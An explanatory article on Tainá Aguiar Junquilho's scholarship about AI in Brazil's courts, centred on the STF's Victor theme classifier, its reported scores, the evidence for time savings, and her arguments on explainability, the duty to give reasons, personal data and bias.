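# Tainá Aguiar Junquilho on artificial intelligence in Brazil's courts

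## Junquilho's work and the courts she writes about

Tainá Aguiar Junquilho is a Brazilian legal scholar who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) in law, mostly about its use in Brazil's courts. She earned a master's degree in procedural law at the Federal University of Espírito Santo and then moved to the University of Brasília (UnB) for a doctorate, according to the author note in Junquilho and Maia Filho's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2021). In Brasília she joined the researchers building Victor, a machine-learning system for the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), Brazil's Supreme Court, which is also its constitutional court. Victor sorts case documents and matches appeals to constitutional questions that the STF has already numbered. She finished the doctorate in 2022 and has since been a professor at the IDP, a private law school and research institute in Brasília.

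Procedural law governs how cases move through the courts, the process Victor was meant to speed up. Junquilho has both training in this field and experience building an AI system for a court, which few people who write on the ethics of court AI have. Having worked on Victor also gives her a stake in its reputation, which matters when she and her co-author judge its results.

Her main writings on the courts are:

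- Maia Filho and Junquilho (2018), *Projeto Victor*: an article on the project in its first phase, which makes the case that machine learning can help with the courts' backlog. Mamede Said Maia Filho was her colleague on Victor.
- Junquilho and Maia Filho (2021): a case study of how the team developed Victor and what it achieved.
- Junquilho (2022), *Aplicação de Inteligência Artificial ao Direito*: her doctoral thesis, on the ethical limits of AI in law, which draws on academic literature, official guidelines and interviews.
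- Junquilho (2022), *Inteligência Artificial no Direito*: a 208-page book that follows the thesis chapter by chapter and adds a practical guide to using AI in justice systems, the GU.IA-Jus.

Her later work also covers AI outside the courts. She and the legal scholar Laura Schertel Mendes wrote a chapter on AI, democracy and the public sphere for the collection *Direito e Tecnologia*. Junquilho also addressed the Senate on bill 2338/2023, a proposed general law on AI. In her slides for the senators, she presented responsible AI as a fundamental right, a position she had already taken in her thesis.

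Junquilho writes both as a builder of a court system and as a critic of such systems. The 2018 article is enthusiastic about Victor, but it also states that people must check what such systems produce and that Brazil should not delay regulating them. In the introduction to her thesis, she expects AI in law to bring benefits such as more equal treatment of similar cases, better case management and lower costs. She also warns that a system could reinforce discrimination, expose personal data in case files, or be opaque, meaning that the people it affects cannot trace how it gets from input to output. Opacity is a particular problem in court because Brazil's Constitution requires judges to give reasons for their decisions. She cites the 2018 article for these risks, so her criticism began before the system was finished.

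### The caseload

Brazil's courts hoped AI would help them handle their volume of cases. Maia Filho and Junquilho cite annual statistics from the National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts. At the end of 2016, 79.7 million cases were pending. The courts had closed 29.4 million cases during the year and received another 29.4 million, so the backlog barely changed. The judiciary cost 1.4% of gross domestic product, and only about 2.7% of its spending went on technology.

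The two authors traced much of the volume of cases to the 1988 Constitution, which is long and detailed and touches almost every area of law. This encouraged people to claim their rights in court and drew judges into disputes over public policy, civil servants' pay and much else. The authors thought ordinary computerisation had not solved the problem, because a database that lets the parties look up the progress of a case does little to get it decided.

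The backlog later rose and then fell. The CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2024* (2024) gives 83.8 million pending cases at the end of 2023, including suspended cases. A year later the total was 80.6 million, according to the CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025), even though the courts had received a record 39.4 million new cases in 2024. They closed 44.8 million that year, also a record. The latest CNJ count, reported in Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026), is 75,011,830 pending cases at the start of 2026. That article puts the 2024 figure at 79.1 million, slightly below the annual report's, so the trend is more reliable than any single number.

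The number of new cases has grown faster than the number of judges. Campos (2026), in *Muitos processos para poucos juízes*, cites a legal yearbook's count of about 40.7 million new cases in 2025, up 61% from 25.3 million in 2009, while the number of judges grew by 18%. According to the CNJ, a Brazilian judge has about 4,300 pending cases and a European judge has 145.

One ruling can change the totals a great deal, so the recent fall can't be credited to technology without further evidence. In 2023 the federal courts' caseload grew by 5.8%, which the CNJ attributed to small claims about the adjustment of workers' severance funds. Those claims were on hold until the STF decided a single case on the subject, which it did in June 2024. That year the federal courts closed 37.6% more cases than in 2023, and their backlog shrank by a tenth. The ruling probably explains part of that.

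### How an appeal reaches the Supreme Court

The CNJ's total for 2024 excludes cases waiting at the STF, most of which are extraordinary appeals and the motions attached to them. In an extraordinary appeal (*recurso extraordinário*), a party asks the STF to decide a constitutional question that arose in an ordinary case, such as a pension claim or a dispute with a bank. The court does not reopen the facts.

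The losing party must use up the ordinary appeals before filing an extraordinary appeal with the court that gave the last decision. The president or vice-president of that court first checks whether the appeal meets the formal requirements, such as the deadline and whether the lower court dealt with the constitutional point, and whether the STF has already settled the question. If the appeal passes, it goes to the STF in Brasília. If the judge blocks it on formal grounds, the party can file an *agravo*, a further appeal asking the STF to take the case anyway. Junquilho and Maia Filho report that the STF received 75,137 cases in 2020, of which 49,783 were extraordinary appeals or *agravos*. They note that the United States Supreme Court receives about 7,000 cases a year and decides no more than 100 in full session.

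A 2004 constitutional amendment created a filter to bring such numbers down, the requirement of general repercussion (*repercussão geral*). Congress regulated it in 2006, and the STF put it fully into practice in 2007. Appellants must now show that the constitutional question matters beyond the parties, for social, political, economic or legal reasons. The justices can refuse an appeal on this ground only by a two-thirds vote, or eight of the eleven. Maia Filho and Junquilho explain that the filter was meant to stop the STF from deciding thousands of identical cases separately, sometimes with different results, and to let a single decision govern all of them.

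The justices number each question they put to this test and call it a "theme". Theme 1291, for example, concerns whether drivers who work through an app are employees of the platform. The STF had it on the agenda for 24 June 2026 but postponed it, Campos reports, and the eventual ruling will serve as the basis for thousands of similar cases. Some themes are narrow, such as Theme 951, which concerns differences in the pay of federal civil servants after a change in their legal status, and an appeal on that subject is easy to recognise. Others are broad. Theme 339 covers the reasons a judge must give for a decision, and Theme 660 covers the right to be heard and to mount a full defence. Junquilho and Maia Filho found that appeals raising such general points often fit several themes.

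The match decides what happens next. Under the Code of Civil Procedure and the STF's internal rules, an appeal that belongs to an existing theme normally goes back to the court it came from, or never leaves it. There it meets one of these outcomes:

- If the STF has accepted the theme but not yet ruled on it, the appeal waits, sometimes for years.
- If the STF has ruled, the lower court applies the ruling. It rejects the appeal when its own decision already agrees with the STF's, and reconsiders that decision when it does not.
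- If the STF has held that the question lacks general repercussion, the appeal ends. Theme 660 is largely of this kind: the STF refused to hear complaints about the right of defence that depend on how a court applied ordinary legislation.

An appeal with the wrong theme number can therefore be held up or fail because of a ruling on a different question. The party can object that its case is different and ask for it to proceed, but it has to notice the error and explain it.

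For some years the filter worked as intended and fewer cases reached the justices. By 2017 the STF was again receiving 103,506 new cases a year, about as many as before 2007, according to Maia Filho and Junquilho. It issued 126,530 decisions that year. Part of the difficulty is that somebody has to open each file, find the documents that matter and recognise the theme before the filter can be applied. The STF wanted Victor to take over part of this work.

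The 2018 article describes that role in two slightly inconsistent ways. According to one passage, the tool's purpose is to determine whether each appeal has general repercussion by checking whether it belongs to a theme. According to a later passage, the algorithm is not meant to make the final decision and will only help staff identify themes more clearly and consistently. The second description fits the procedure better, because an appeal may raise an important new question that matches no theme, and only the justices can decide whether such an appeal has general repercussion.

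### The National Council of Justice

The 2004 amendment that created general repercussion also created the CNJ. The Council has fifteen members, most of them judges, and the president of the STF chairs it. It supervises the courts' administration and finances, disciplines judges and publishes the statistics cited above, but it cannot overturn a judgment.

The CNJ acts mainly through resolutions, which set general rules for the courts. Junquilho and Maia Filho mention several that prepared the ground for AI, including Resolution 335, which set up a shared digital platform for the judiciary, and Resolution 331, which established a national database of cases. In 2008 the STF upheld a CNJ resolution against nepotism and confirmed that the Constitution lets the Council make rules that bind the courts directly, without a statute. The Council can make these rules only within its own field. Only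 Congress can legislate on procedure, so a resolution can govern how a court buys, tests or supervises a computer system but cannot change what an appellant has to prove.

The STF is not subject to the CNJ, as the CNJ notes in its statistical summary, so Resolution 331 applies only to the other courts. The AI rules that the CNJ issued in 2020 and replaced in 2025 also bind only the courts below the STF, and so do not cover Victor, the STF system that Junquilho knows best. In practice the two bodies are more closely connected than this suggests, because the same person heads both. Edson Fachin has done so since 2025. In June 2026 he defended the use of AI against abusive litigation while maintaining that it would not replace judges, Brasil 247 reported.

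### Classifiers and generative AI

Victor is a classifier, a program that assigns each item to one or more categories on a fixed list. Its developers train it on examples that people have already labelled, in this case appeals that STF staff had assigned to themes, instead of writing out rules. In the cycle that Marin (2026) describes in *Treinamento de IA*, the program makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer, changes its internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this millions of times. An untrained classifier might assign an appeal about civil servants' pay to a banking theme, but each correction gives more weight to the words and phrases that tend to appear in appeals under Theme 951. The developers then test the classifier on labelled appeals that it has not seen and count the mistakes. This method needs a great many examples, and Junquilho and Maia Filho observe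 that the STF's congestion supplied them, which in their account is one reason why Brazil was first to apply AI in a constitutional court. Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, is trained in a similar cycle, but it learns to predict the next piece of a text and can therefore write something new, such as a summary of a case or a draft judgment. This means it can cite a precedent that does not exist, whereas a classifier can only choose a wrong theme from its list. A generated draft is also harder to mark, because a good draft may take many forms and there is no single correct label to compare it with.

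## Efficiency: what the Victor project built and what its results show

The two authors made the efficiency case for Victor twice: as a forecast in Maia Filho and Junquilho's article of 2018 and, with results to report, in Junquilho and Maia Filho's case study of 2021. The argument has four premises:

- Brazil's courts are congested.
- Much of the load is repetitive, because the STF receives large numbers of appeals that raise the same question.
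- Machine learning handles repetitive work well.
- If a classifier takes over routine sorting, the STF can give the time to difficult cases, which the authors regard as its proper work as guardian of the Constitution.

The caseload figures support the first premise, and Victor's data and scores are relevant to the second and third. The fourth is harder to establish because sorting has to take less time and the court has to use the time saved elsewhere. In 2018 the authors expected the models to save time by making it unnecessary to go through a whole file to find its theme.

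They also expected benefits other than speed. Equality requires courts to decide recurring situations in the same way, so a system that recognises such situations should help courts treat like cases alike. The STF would also learn from the data who litigates most, which themes attract the most appeals, which constitutional questions people most often take to court, and which recurring disputes still have no theme.

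### The aims of the 2015 Code

Junquilho widened the argument in her thesis. She does not think AI can cure everything that is wrong with the courts, but she holds that it can help put the 2015 Code of Civil Procedure into practice. The Code asks for efficient proceedings and consistent case law, and it encourages ways of settling disputes other than a judgment. She matches five uses of machine learning to its provisions:

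| Use | Example | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive models | Estimating how a court tends to rule | Art. 63, choice of court by contract; Art. 926, consistent case law |
| Organising documents | Sorting files and grouping similar cases | Art. 8, efficiency |
| Text search | Finding similar earlier decisions | Art. 926 |
| Automating documents | Producing routine notices and drafts | Art. 8 |
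| Automated decisions | Supporting or drafting a ruling | Art. 489, adequate reasons |

Victor is a tool for organising documents, so on this scheme it serves efficiency. But Junquilho recognises that the Code's aims can conflict. Drawing on the legal scholar Harry Surden, she warns that a court trying to keep its case law consistent may apply a precedent to a case that differs in a relevant way, and so fail to give the reasons that Article 489 requires. A theme label carries the same risk, because two appeals may use almost the same words and still differ on a decisive fact.

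### How the team built Victor

The STF gave the work to the University of Brasília to avoid overloading its own technology staff and to have lawyers, software engineers and computer scientists work on the problem together. Junquilho and Maia Filho divide the project into three phases.

In the first phase, the team had to turn the files into text. Appeals come from courts all over Brazil, which use several incompatible electronic systems, and many files were scans of paper. The team ran optical character recognition on the scans, which converts the image of each letter into a character that a program can process. The output contained errors, but the authors found it reliable enough after cleaning. Salomão, Tauk and colleagues (2023), in *Inteligência Artificial*, a study of court systems by a research centre at the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), add that some files reached the STF divided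 into documents and others as a single volume. Junquilho and Maia Filho concluded that Brazil must invest in well-structured court data before AI can do much for its courts.

The second phase dealt with the undivided files. Legal researchers watched STF staff at work and saw that they relied on five kinds of document:

- the judgment under appeal;
- the extraordinary appeal itself;
- the *agravo*, if there was one;
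- the order on whether the appeal could go forward;
- the original trial judgment.

The team labelled a set of documents by hand and trained models to recognise each kind. The original plan did not include this document separator, but the STF needed it urgently. By late 2018 the team had worked with about 14,000 cases, mostly on this task. The authors credit the separator with saving staff time, though they give no figures. This is plausible because a person can see at a glance whether the program has opened the right document.

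The third task, and the project's main purpose, was matching appeals to themes. The team chose the 27 most frequent themes, since these supplied the most examples, and the lawyers divided them into six subject groups. The lawyers then began "tagging", which meant reading and rereading appeals that STF staff had already assigned to a theme and picking out the keywords that, in their judgment, identified it. Other lawyers on the team reviewed the choices. The technology team compared the resulting lists with the features its own programs had extracted from the same appeals.

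The authors do not report how closely the two matched. That would be useful to know because a program can learn incidental clues. If one law firm files most of the appeals on a theme, for instance, the program might identify the theme by the firm's standard phrases, which would stop working once the firm changed its template.

The comparison showed that many appeals needed more than one label. Themes 339 and 660, on the reasons judges give for decisions and the right of defence, often overlap with other themes, while Theme 951, on a 47.11% adjustment to an advance paid to federal civil servants, seldom does. For example, if an appellant complains that a judge refused to admit an expert report and did not explain why, the appeal could fit Themes 339, 660 and 424, the last of which covers the refusal of evidence. The technology team therefore chose methods that estimate the probability of each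 of the 27 themes separately, so that Victor can suggest several for one appeal.

Theme 660 has the most cases of any theme on the authors' list. Some of the STF's most repetitive work is therefore also among the hardest to label, which weakens the premise that repetition makes sorting easy.

### What the scores measure

Cármen Lúcia, then president of the STF, announced the first result in August 2018. Victor had reached 84% precision in tests on the 27 themes, which made up 60% of those the court regularly identified. The 2021 paper reports an F1 score of 0.927 and 22,600 cases, collected between April 2017 and April 2019.

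These figures do not show a rise from 84% to 93%, because they are different measures. Precision is the share of the labels a classifier assigns that are right. Recall is the share of the right labels that it finds. A classifier can have high precision and low recall if it labels only the obvious cases. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose precision and recall are both 0.927. Victor would then miss about 73 of every 1,000 correct labels, and about 73 of every 1,000 labels it assigned would be wrong. Precision of 0.99 and recall of about 0.87 would give the same F1 score, but only 10 of every 1,000 assigned labels would be wrong, and Victor would miss about 128 of every 1,000 correct labels. Swapping the precision and recall values would swap these two error counts.

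When Victor misses a theme, staff can still find it as they did before, but if Victor applies a wrong label and nobody corrects it, the appellant could lose the appeal. Junquilho and Maia Filho publish neither precision nor recall for the 2021 result, so readers can't tell which kind of error is more common.

The authors infer from the score that Victor came very close to 100% accuracy. Accuracy is a different measure, because it also counts the themes that a classifier correctly leaves out. If an appeal belongs to just one of the 27 themes, a program that never assigns a label still gets 26 of 27 yes-or-no answers right, which gives it 96% accuracy but an F1 score of zero. The team chose F1, the more demanding measure, and 0.927 is a good result on it, but it is not the percentage of appeals that Victor sorts correctly.

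A single score can also hide poor results on themes with few cases. Theme 406 had only 46 cases and Theme 409 had 48. If the team pooled all the labels, Victor could fail on both themes with little effect on the overall score. The paper doesn't give scores for individual themes or the number of cases the team set aside for testing.

It is also unclear which appeals the team used for training. According to Salomão and colleagues, the team trained the version then in operation on 22,000 appeals from 2014 to 2017, an earlier period than the one in the 2021 paper. The two sources may describe different versions, or one may have the dates wrong. An outside evaluator would need to know which appeals the team used to keep them out of the test.

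The staff's own labels served as the right answers, so the score measures agreement with the staff. If the staff regularly made the same mistake, Victor would score well by repeating it. The claim that like cases will get like treatment depends on comparing Victor's score with how often two members of staff agree on the same appeal, and the authors did not make that comparison. If staff members agree about 93% of the time, Victor is roughly as consistent as they are, but if they agree 99% of the time, it is clearly worse.

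### What the appeals were about

The same data served the authors' other purpose, finding out what fills the STF's docket. They give these totals:

| Subject | Themes listed | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 7 | 12,166 |
| Social security | 11 | 4,006 |
| Public treasury | 5 | 3,153 |
| Small claims courts | 1 | 1,354 |
| Moral damages | 2 | 1,091 |
| Banking | 1 | 61 |

The totals add up to 21,831, which is 769 short of 22,600, probably because of a clerical error. The authors' full list contains 28 themes, but Theme 766, on the requirements for social security benefits, is missing from the groups. Adding its 808 cases gives 22,639, which rounds to 22,600. The omission would also explain why the authors write of twelve social security themes when their table has eleven. The order of the groups is the same with or without Theme 766.

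These numbers support the premise that the caseload is repetitive, since more than half of the cases raise one of seven procedural questions. The sample somewhat exaggerates the repetition because the team picked the most frequent themes.

The claim that Victor revealed the biggest litigants has much less support. The authors publish no count of the parties and infer who they are from the subject of each theme. They write that most cases reaching the STF involve the state and concern social security, but social security accounts for only about a fifth of the cases in their data. They also conclude from a single theme, with 61 cases or about 0.3% of the total, that banks appear frequently. Banks may be parties to appeals under other themes, but only a count of the parties would show this.

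### Whether Victor saves time

Junquilho and Maia Filho report that the STF decided many more general-repercussion themes in 2020 and write that Victor "certainly" contributed. They also write that Victor drastically reduces the time staff spend searching documents and case law. They don't compare times before and after Victor for either claim.

Victor's link to the 2020 decisions is indirect at best, because the justices decide themes. Victor could have helped by freeing staff to prepare those decisions, but the paper gives no evidence that it did. According to Salomão and colleagues, the STF put the system into use in 2020, which left little time for such an effect. The paper also reports that the STF received fewer cases in 2020 than in 2019, which alone could have left more time for deciding themes. Because the paper's authors have a stake in Victor, an outside measurement would be more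 convincing than their judgment.

The FGV study comes closest to one. Its researchers sent the courts a questionnaire and began visiting them in 2022. They found that a relevant gain in productivity from Victor could not yet be measured, because staff reviewed its suggestions the same way they analysed appeals without it. The study relies heavily on the courts' own answers, but the STF had no obvious reason to play down the benefits of its best-known system.

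Victor needs about five seconds to convert a file to text, separate the documents, classify them and suggest themes. At that rate it could process all the extraordinary appeals and *agravos* of 2020, nearly 50,000 files, in about 69 hours, so computing speed was not the obstacle. But if staff still read each file as before, Victor adds a step without removing any. The saving that the authors forecast in 2018 depended on staff no longer having to go through the whole file.

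The court could let staff check only doubtful suggestions, or only the documents Victor relied on. This would save time but let more wrong labels through, so whether a lighter check is worthwhile depends on the error rates, which the 2021 paper leaves out. The court could run a trial in which some staff sort appeals with Victor's suggestions and others sort similar appeals without them, then compare their times and mistakes.

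A later and more favourable assessment, Coelho's (2025) master's dissertation *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, concludes that Victor has made the STF significantly faster and more efficient. Coelho used documents, interviews and the court's answers to eleven questions. Staff may have come to rely on Victor more since the FGV visits, which would explain why the two findings differ. Still, answers from the court that runs the system are weaker evidence than a timed comparison. Coelho also found that the STF does not publish Victor's inferences. This limits what outsiders can check and, as Junquilho's work on explainability shows, what the parties can contest.

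### Victor among other court systems

Another court's system, Athos, seems to have saved a good deal of work. The Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the highest court for non-constitutional federal law, has used it since 2019. Athos turns each document into a list of 300 numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists even when their wording differs. Staff can then group similar cases and handle them together. Salomão and colleagues report that six people now screen cases for repetitive questions, down from 32, and get better results.

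The developers of Athos admit that its effects are hard to measure, and the study does not separate the software's contribution from other changes in the office. Still, a smaller team doing the same job is more direct evidence of efficiency than an F1 score. It supports the general argument of the two Victor papers, but not their claims about Victor.

Junquilho's thesis places both systems in a survey of AI in Brazil's courts. Using an earlier FGV report, she counts 64 projects, finished or under development, in 47 courts. Most came from the courts' own technology teams, some with help from universities or companies, and they do a wide range of jobs:

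- In Pernambuco, Elis sorts tax enforcement cases, which make up more than half of the state court's pending actions.
- LEIA, which the company Softplan developed with several state courts, suggests links between cases and binding precedents.
- A labour court in Rio de Janeiro was working on models to predict whether the parties will settle and whether a higher court will reverse a judgment.
- Mato Grosso planned a system to draft judgments for judges.

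The survey is good evidence that courts wanted AI to handle repetitive work. Junquilho's table lists each project's developers and functions but no measured results, so it doesn't show that the systems succeeded. She had trouble finding information about many of the projects and takes this as a sign that the judiciary is not open enough about them.

In 2018 Junquilho and Maia Filho expected the STF to make Victor available to appeal courts around the country. Salomão and colleagues found that the STF had not shared it with any other court and had kept its code closed. Junquilho and Maia Filho also hoped that Victor would inspire similar projects, and by the STF's own account, which Coelho quotes, it did.

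In 2025 Victor was still doing the jobs the team had built it for. According to Coelho, it converts images to text, separates and classifies documents, and identifies the most common themes, and the court's presidency administers it. It has to be retrained regularly because the STF keeps creating themes and the most frequent ones change.

The STF has meanwhile added other tools, and Silva and Souza's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on the Brazilian Judiciary* lists three: RAFA 2030, VitórIA and MARIA. RAFA 2030, in use since 2022, suggests which of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals a case relates to. Its developers trained it on only four of the goals because the others had too few examples. According to Salomão and colleagues, it makes the classification more uniform but does not affect productivity. The authors' hope for more equal treatment therefore does not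 depend on saving time, although sorting cases by development goal matters far less to the parties than sorting them by theme.

VitórIA groups cases with similar texts. MARIA is a generative system that drafts texts for staff to revise, a much broader task than choosing from 27 themes. AI now also has a permanent place in the court's administration. *Ato Regulamentar nº 30, de 26 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026), an STF regulation, lists an Artificial Intelligence Unit within the technology secretariat.

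## Explainability, due process and bias

In their 2018 article on Victor, Maia Filho and Junquilho discussed the risks of court AI in a single paragraph. Four years later, Junquilho wrote her thesis on those risks, above all opacity, discriminatory bias and loss of privacy. She holds that people have a fundamental right to ethical AI, by which she means AI with limits that keep these harms under control.

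She starts her argument for the right by claiming that AI is not neutral. People choose the data, write the algorithm, hire the team and decide how much error to accept, so people must answer for the results. She concludes that the ethical design of AI should be a fundamental right because the technology affects so many decisions and can damage democracy, privacy and equality. These risks are a reason to give builders and courts duties, but they don't settle who can claim the right or what a judge should order when someone breaches it. She cites no article of the Constitution at this point. Her later discussion of courts relies more on the rights to a reasoned decision and to a hearing, which are already in the Constitution.

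### How she looked for common limits

Junquilho wanted to know which ethical limits already command agreement. She began with academic articles from 2017 to 2021 in the Web of Science, an index of journals. Three searches gave her 503 articles on ethics and AI, 73 on AI, decision making and law, and 61 on AI, principles and law. She used a text-mining program to count their most frequent words. Next she compared the European ethical charter on AI in judicial systems with the CNJ's 2020 resolution. Finally she interviewed eleven people, for about an hour each:

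- three technologists: one from the University of Brasília's AI laboratory, one from a federal appeal court's innovation laboratory, and a computer scientist on TikTok's safety council in Brazil;
- four judges: a trial judge, a state appeal judge and the presidents of the STJ and the STF;
- four academics who study the ethical consequences of AI, two in law and two in sociology.

She then compared the three sets of results, a procedure called triangulation. A result found in all three is more credible than a result found in only one. The same principles and worries appeared in all three.

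The agreement is weaker than it looks because a word count shows what scholars write about, not what they think of it. An article that dismisses transparency as useless adds as much to the count as one that defends it. The interviews also have a gap, since Junquilho chose nobody in the role of litigant, practising lawyer or public defender. The computer scientist made a related complaint that the debate on regulation does not reach the people who suffer the greatest effects.

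### The six principles

Junquilho gives the result the acronym TREPES. She lists the six principles without defining them one by one, but other passages of the thesis indicate what she means:

| Principle | Meaning in the thesis |
|---|---|
| Transparency | People can understand when a case involves AI and what risks that carries |
| Responsibility | Everyone who works on a system answers for its effects and tries to reduce harm |
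| Equity | Results do not discriminate, and developers take care to promote diversity |
| Accountability | Outsiders can audit the system, and those in charge account for its results (an interviewee's definition) |
| Explainability | Users learn, within the limits of each model, how well it works, how it may fail and what risks it poses |
| Sustainability | AI benefits the planet and social well-being |

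Some of these overlap. When Junquilho translates an English list that includes "accountability", she gives the Portuguese words for both responsibility and accountability. Her accounts of transparency and explainability are also very similar.

Agreement on the six principles would rule out a system that a court keeps secret or that nobody answers for, but it would not tell a court what to do when two principles conflict. In Junquilho's own example, the manager of a project may have to choose between an accurate but opaque model and a clearer one that makes more mistakes, and has no scientific criteria for the choice. The principle of explainability supports choosing the clearer model, but the parties whose cases that model gets wrong could reasonably prefer the other. One of the law professors had compared the ethics documents and found the same vocabulary in all of them, but no concrete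 indicators.

Junquilho accepts that the principles are not enough. She looked for an ethical minimum for AI in law, but the one she found applies equally to a hospital or a bank. The duty to give reasons is particular to courts.

### What a party might want explained

Suppose Victor suggests Theme 660, on the right of defence, for an appeal. Transparency about the system would mean telling the public that the STF uses Victor, which themes it covers and how often it is wrong. An explanation of this output would identify the phrases in the appeal that made Theme 660 likely, or a change of wording that would have made it unlikely. The judge's reasons must show that the appeal raises the same legal question that the STF settled under Theme 660, which a list of influential phrases can't do.

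Junquilho does not consistently distinguish between these. She rightly says that publishing source code is not enough, because most people cannot read it and it may not reveal why a trained model gave a certain answer. She notes that a "right to explanation" could mean a right to information about a system's risks or to the reason for a particular result. She prefers the first meaning because she considers it more effective and easier to put into practice. But information about risks is a weak basis for due process, because a party who learns that a system errs in 7% of cases still doesn't know whether its case is one of them.

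The technologist from the Brasília laboratory similarly suggested talking about how often deep learning models are right instead of how they can be explained, because they may have billions of variables. This raises the same problem. The technologist from the federal court asked whether people would be satisfied to know that a different input would have led to a different decision. Knowing this could help a party. For example, if Victor no longer matches an appeal to Theme 660 once a standard paragraph about the right of defence is removed, the appellant can argue that the match depends on boilerplate.

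Several interviewees also pointed to obstacles. Companies protect their models as trade secrets, and the most accurate models are usually the hardest to interpret. Trade secrecy hardly applies to Victor, which a public university built with the STF. The technologist who raised the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability acknowledged that it does not always hold. A court can test it by running a simple model on the same appeals and comparing the scores.

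Junquilho later returned to the subject in *Transparência sobre o emprego de inteligência artificial no Judiciário* (Maranhão, Junquilho and Tasso, 2023), which proposes a governance model for transparency about the courts' use of AI.

### The argument from the duty to give reasons

Under Article 489 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge who merely cites a precedent, without showing that the case fits it, has not given reasons. Junquilho writes that opaque models make it harder for courts to meet the duty to give reasons and, as a result, to respect due process. She does not set the argument out in steps. One reconstruction is:

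1. A court must give reasons that the parties can understand and challenge.
2. An opaque output comes with no such reasons.
3. If a decision rests only on that output, it has no other reasons behind it.
4. The decision is therefore unreasoned and breaches the court's duty.

The first two steps follow her text closely, while the third and fourth are additions that complete the argument.

One objection is that the judge can give reasons separate from the program's. Judges have long taken suggestions from clerks, and higher courts review the written reasons without asking how the clerks arrived at them. Some of Junquilho's own material supports this objection, since the trial judge told her that part of legal knowledge is intuitive, whatever the written reasons say. If courts accept intuition from a person, it is not clear why they should demand more of a program that only makes suggestions.

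Junquilho does not answer the objection directly. Her interviewees all insisted on human review, and the trial judge thought it difficult to make a decision fully transparent if an opaque system had contributed to it in any way. Her discussion of "technological decisionism", a term she takes from the legal scholars Nunes and Marques, offers a better reply. A system may treat an unusual case as a standard one, and the party may not know why. Reasons written for the standard case do not help, because the party disputes whether its case is standard. This problem applies directly to Victor's theme suggestions.

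The best-known court ruling on the problem comes from Wisconsin, in the case of Eric Loomis, who was arrested in 2013. The judge who sentenced him had consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Loomis argued that due process entitled him to know how the program had reached its result. The state's supreme court ruled against him, although neither he nor the sentencing court had seen the method. But it required judges who use COMPAS to name other factors that independently support the sentence, as the objection proposes. Junquilho's main text wrongly describes the dispute as one about bail, though her footnote correctly refers to sentencing. She also writes that the United States Supreme Court declined the case because it felt unprepared for the technical issues, but the court gave no reasons.

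Separate reasons protect a party only if somebody has done the work independently of the system. STF staff were still doing that work when the Getulio Vargas Foundation's researchers visited, so the objection was a good one at that time, but Victor was not saving measurable time either. If staff came to rely on the labels, the court would save time, but its decisions would rest more heavily on an unexplained output. Junquilho's case for efficiency conflicts here with her case for explainability, and she does not say how much checking a court could safely give up.

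### An appeal under the wrong theme

An appellant might argue that a statute itself denies people a fair hearing, a constitutional question that no theme covers. The appeal would use much the same vocabulary as the thousands under Theme 660, most of which challenge how a court applied ordinary legislation. If Victor suggested Theme 660 and a busy official agreed, the appeal would go back to the lower court, which would reject it.

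The party sees an order with a theme number and can object that its case is different without knowing anything about Victor. A clear legal explanation of why the case was matched to that theme would help the party more than a technical account of the software.

But the order does not have to state whether Victor suggested the theme or whether anyone read the whole appeal. Coelho found that the STF does not publish Victor's inferences, so the party also cannot find out how often staff reject suggestions of Theme 660. Without that information, it cannot show that its case is part of a pattern. The appeal judge Junquilho interviewed thought courts might require claimants to show why their case differs from one already decided. If the STF did that, it would be unfair not to tell them which features of the appeal led to the match.

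Other scholars have examined Victor from a constitutional standpoint. Teixeira and Ferreira (2024), in *Entre acesso à justiça, publicidade e contraditório*, treat the explainability of Victor and VitórIA as a matter of access to justice, publicity and the right to be heard. Silveira, Ribeiro and Freitas, in *Uma análise da adequação normativa e constitucional do Projeto Victor*, consider whether the project complies with the Constitution and applicable rules. Morais and Silva, in *Projeto Victor e MCDA-C*, consider whether it is compatible with the European charter.

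In the example, publicity would let outsiders look for patterns of error across many appeals, while the right to be heard means that each appellant should be able to respond to the suggested theme before the court acts on it. The STF could satisfy one without the other, for instance by publishing yearly error rates but never showing a party the suggestion in its own case.

Junquilho also considers Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, which lets people request a review of automated decisions that affect their interests. She asks whether this would make every judgment that used AI open to appeal, and concludes that procedural law needs new rules to address this. Article 20 would probably not help the appellant in the example, because it covers decisions made solely by automated means and an official confirmed the theme.

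### Personal data in case files

The case files that developers use to train court AI contain names, taxpayer numbers and often medical records. The trial judge told Junquilho about a disability claimant with HIV who did not want it mentioned at the hearing because the witnesses would find out. A file like that could end up in a training set. Most proceedings in Brazil are public, but people who accept that a neighbour could read their file may still object to a company copying millions of files.

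The technologist from the federal court pointed out that a developer who removes all sensitive data may also remove children's cases, so the system will learn nothing about them. Junquilho similarly asks whether a ban on using such data could exclude the groups it is meant to protect. Most of the interviewees who discussed data were unsure how to apply the law, although one law professor thought the LGPD was already sufficient.

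Data storage is another problem. In 2020 the São Paulo state court cancelled a R$1.3 billion contract with Microsoft after the CNJ had suspended it because it involved a foreign company storing judicial data. But keeping data in Brazil does not make it safe. Hackers attacked the STJ in November 2020 and the Rio Grande do Sul state court in April 2021.

Junquilho nevertheless wants court data to be more open, provided that courts protect personal information, because closed data favours parties who can pay for analysis. She cites labour cases in which courts refused to approve settlements between Uber and drivers, alleging "fraud by means of algorithms". In one, the parties filed their settlement less than 24 hours before judgment. Individual drivers have no comparable data, whereas a company that can predict which panels will rule against it can settle those cases, let the others go to judgment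 and so influence the case law.

### Whether AI adds bias, copies it or reveals it

Junquilho bases her account of bias largely on the work of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who calls harmful algorithms "weapons of math destruction". A model trained on past decisions reproduces the prejudices in them. If a bank used to refuse loans to people from poor districts, its model will refuse them too, and those refusals will become data for the next model. Junquilho adds that prejudice can enter through the labels people attach to training examples. One of the law professors told her that removing race, sex and religion from the data may not be enough, because a model can pick up the same information from other details, such as an address.

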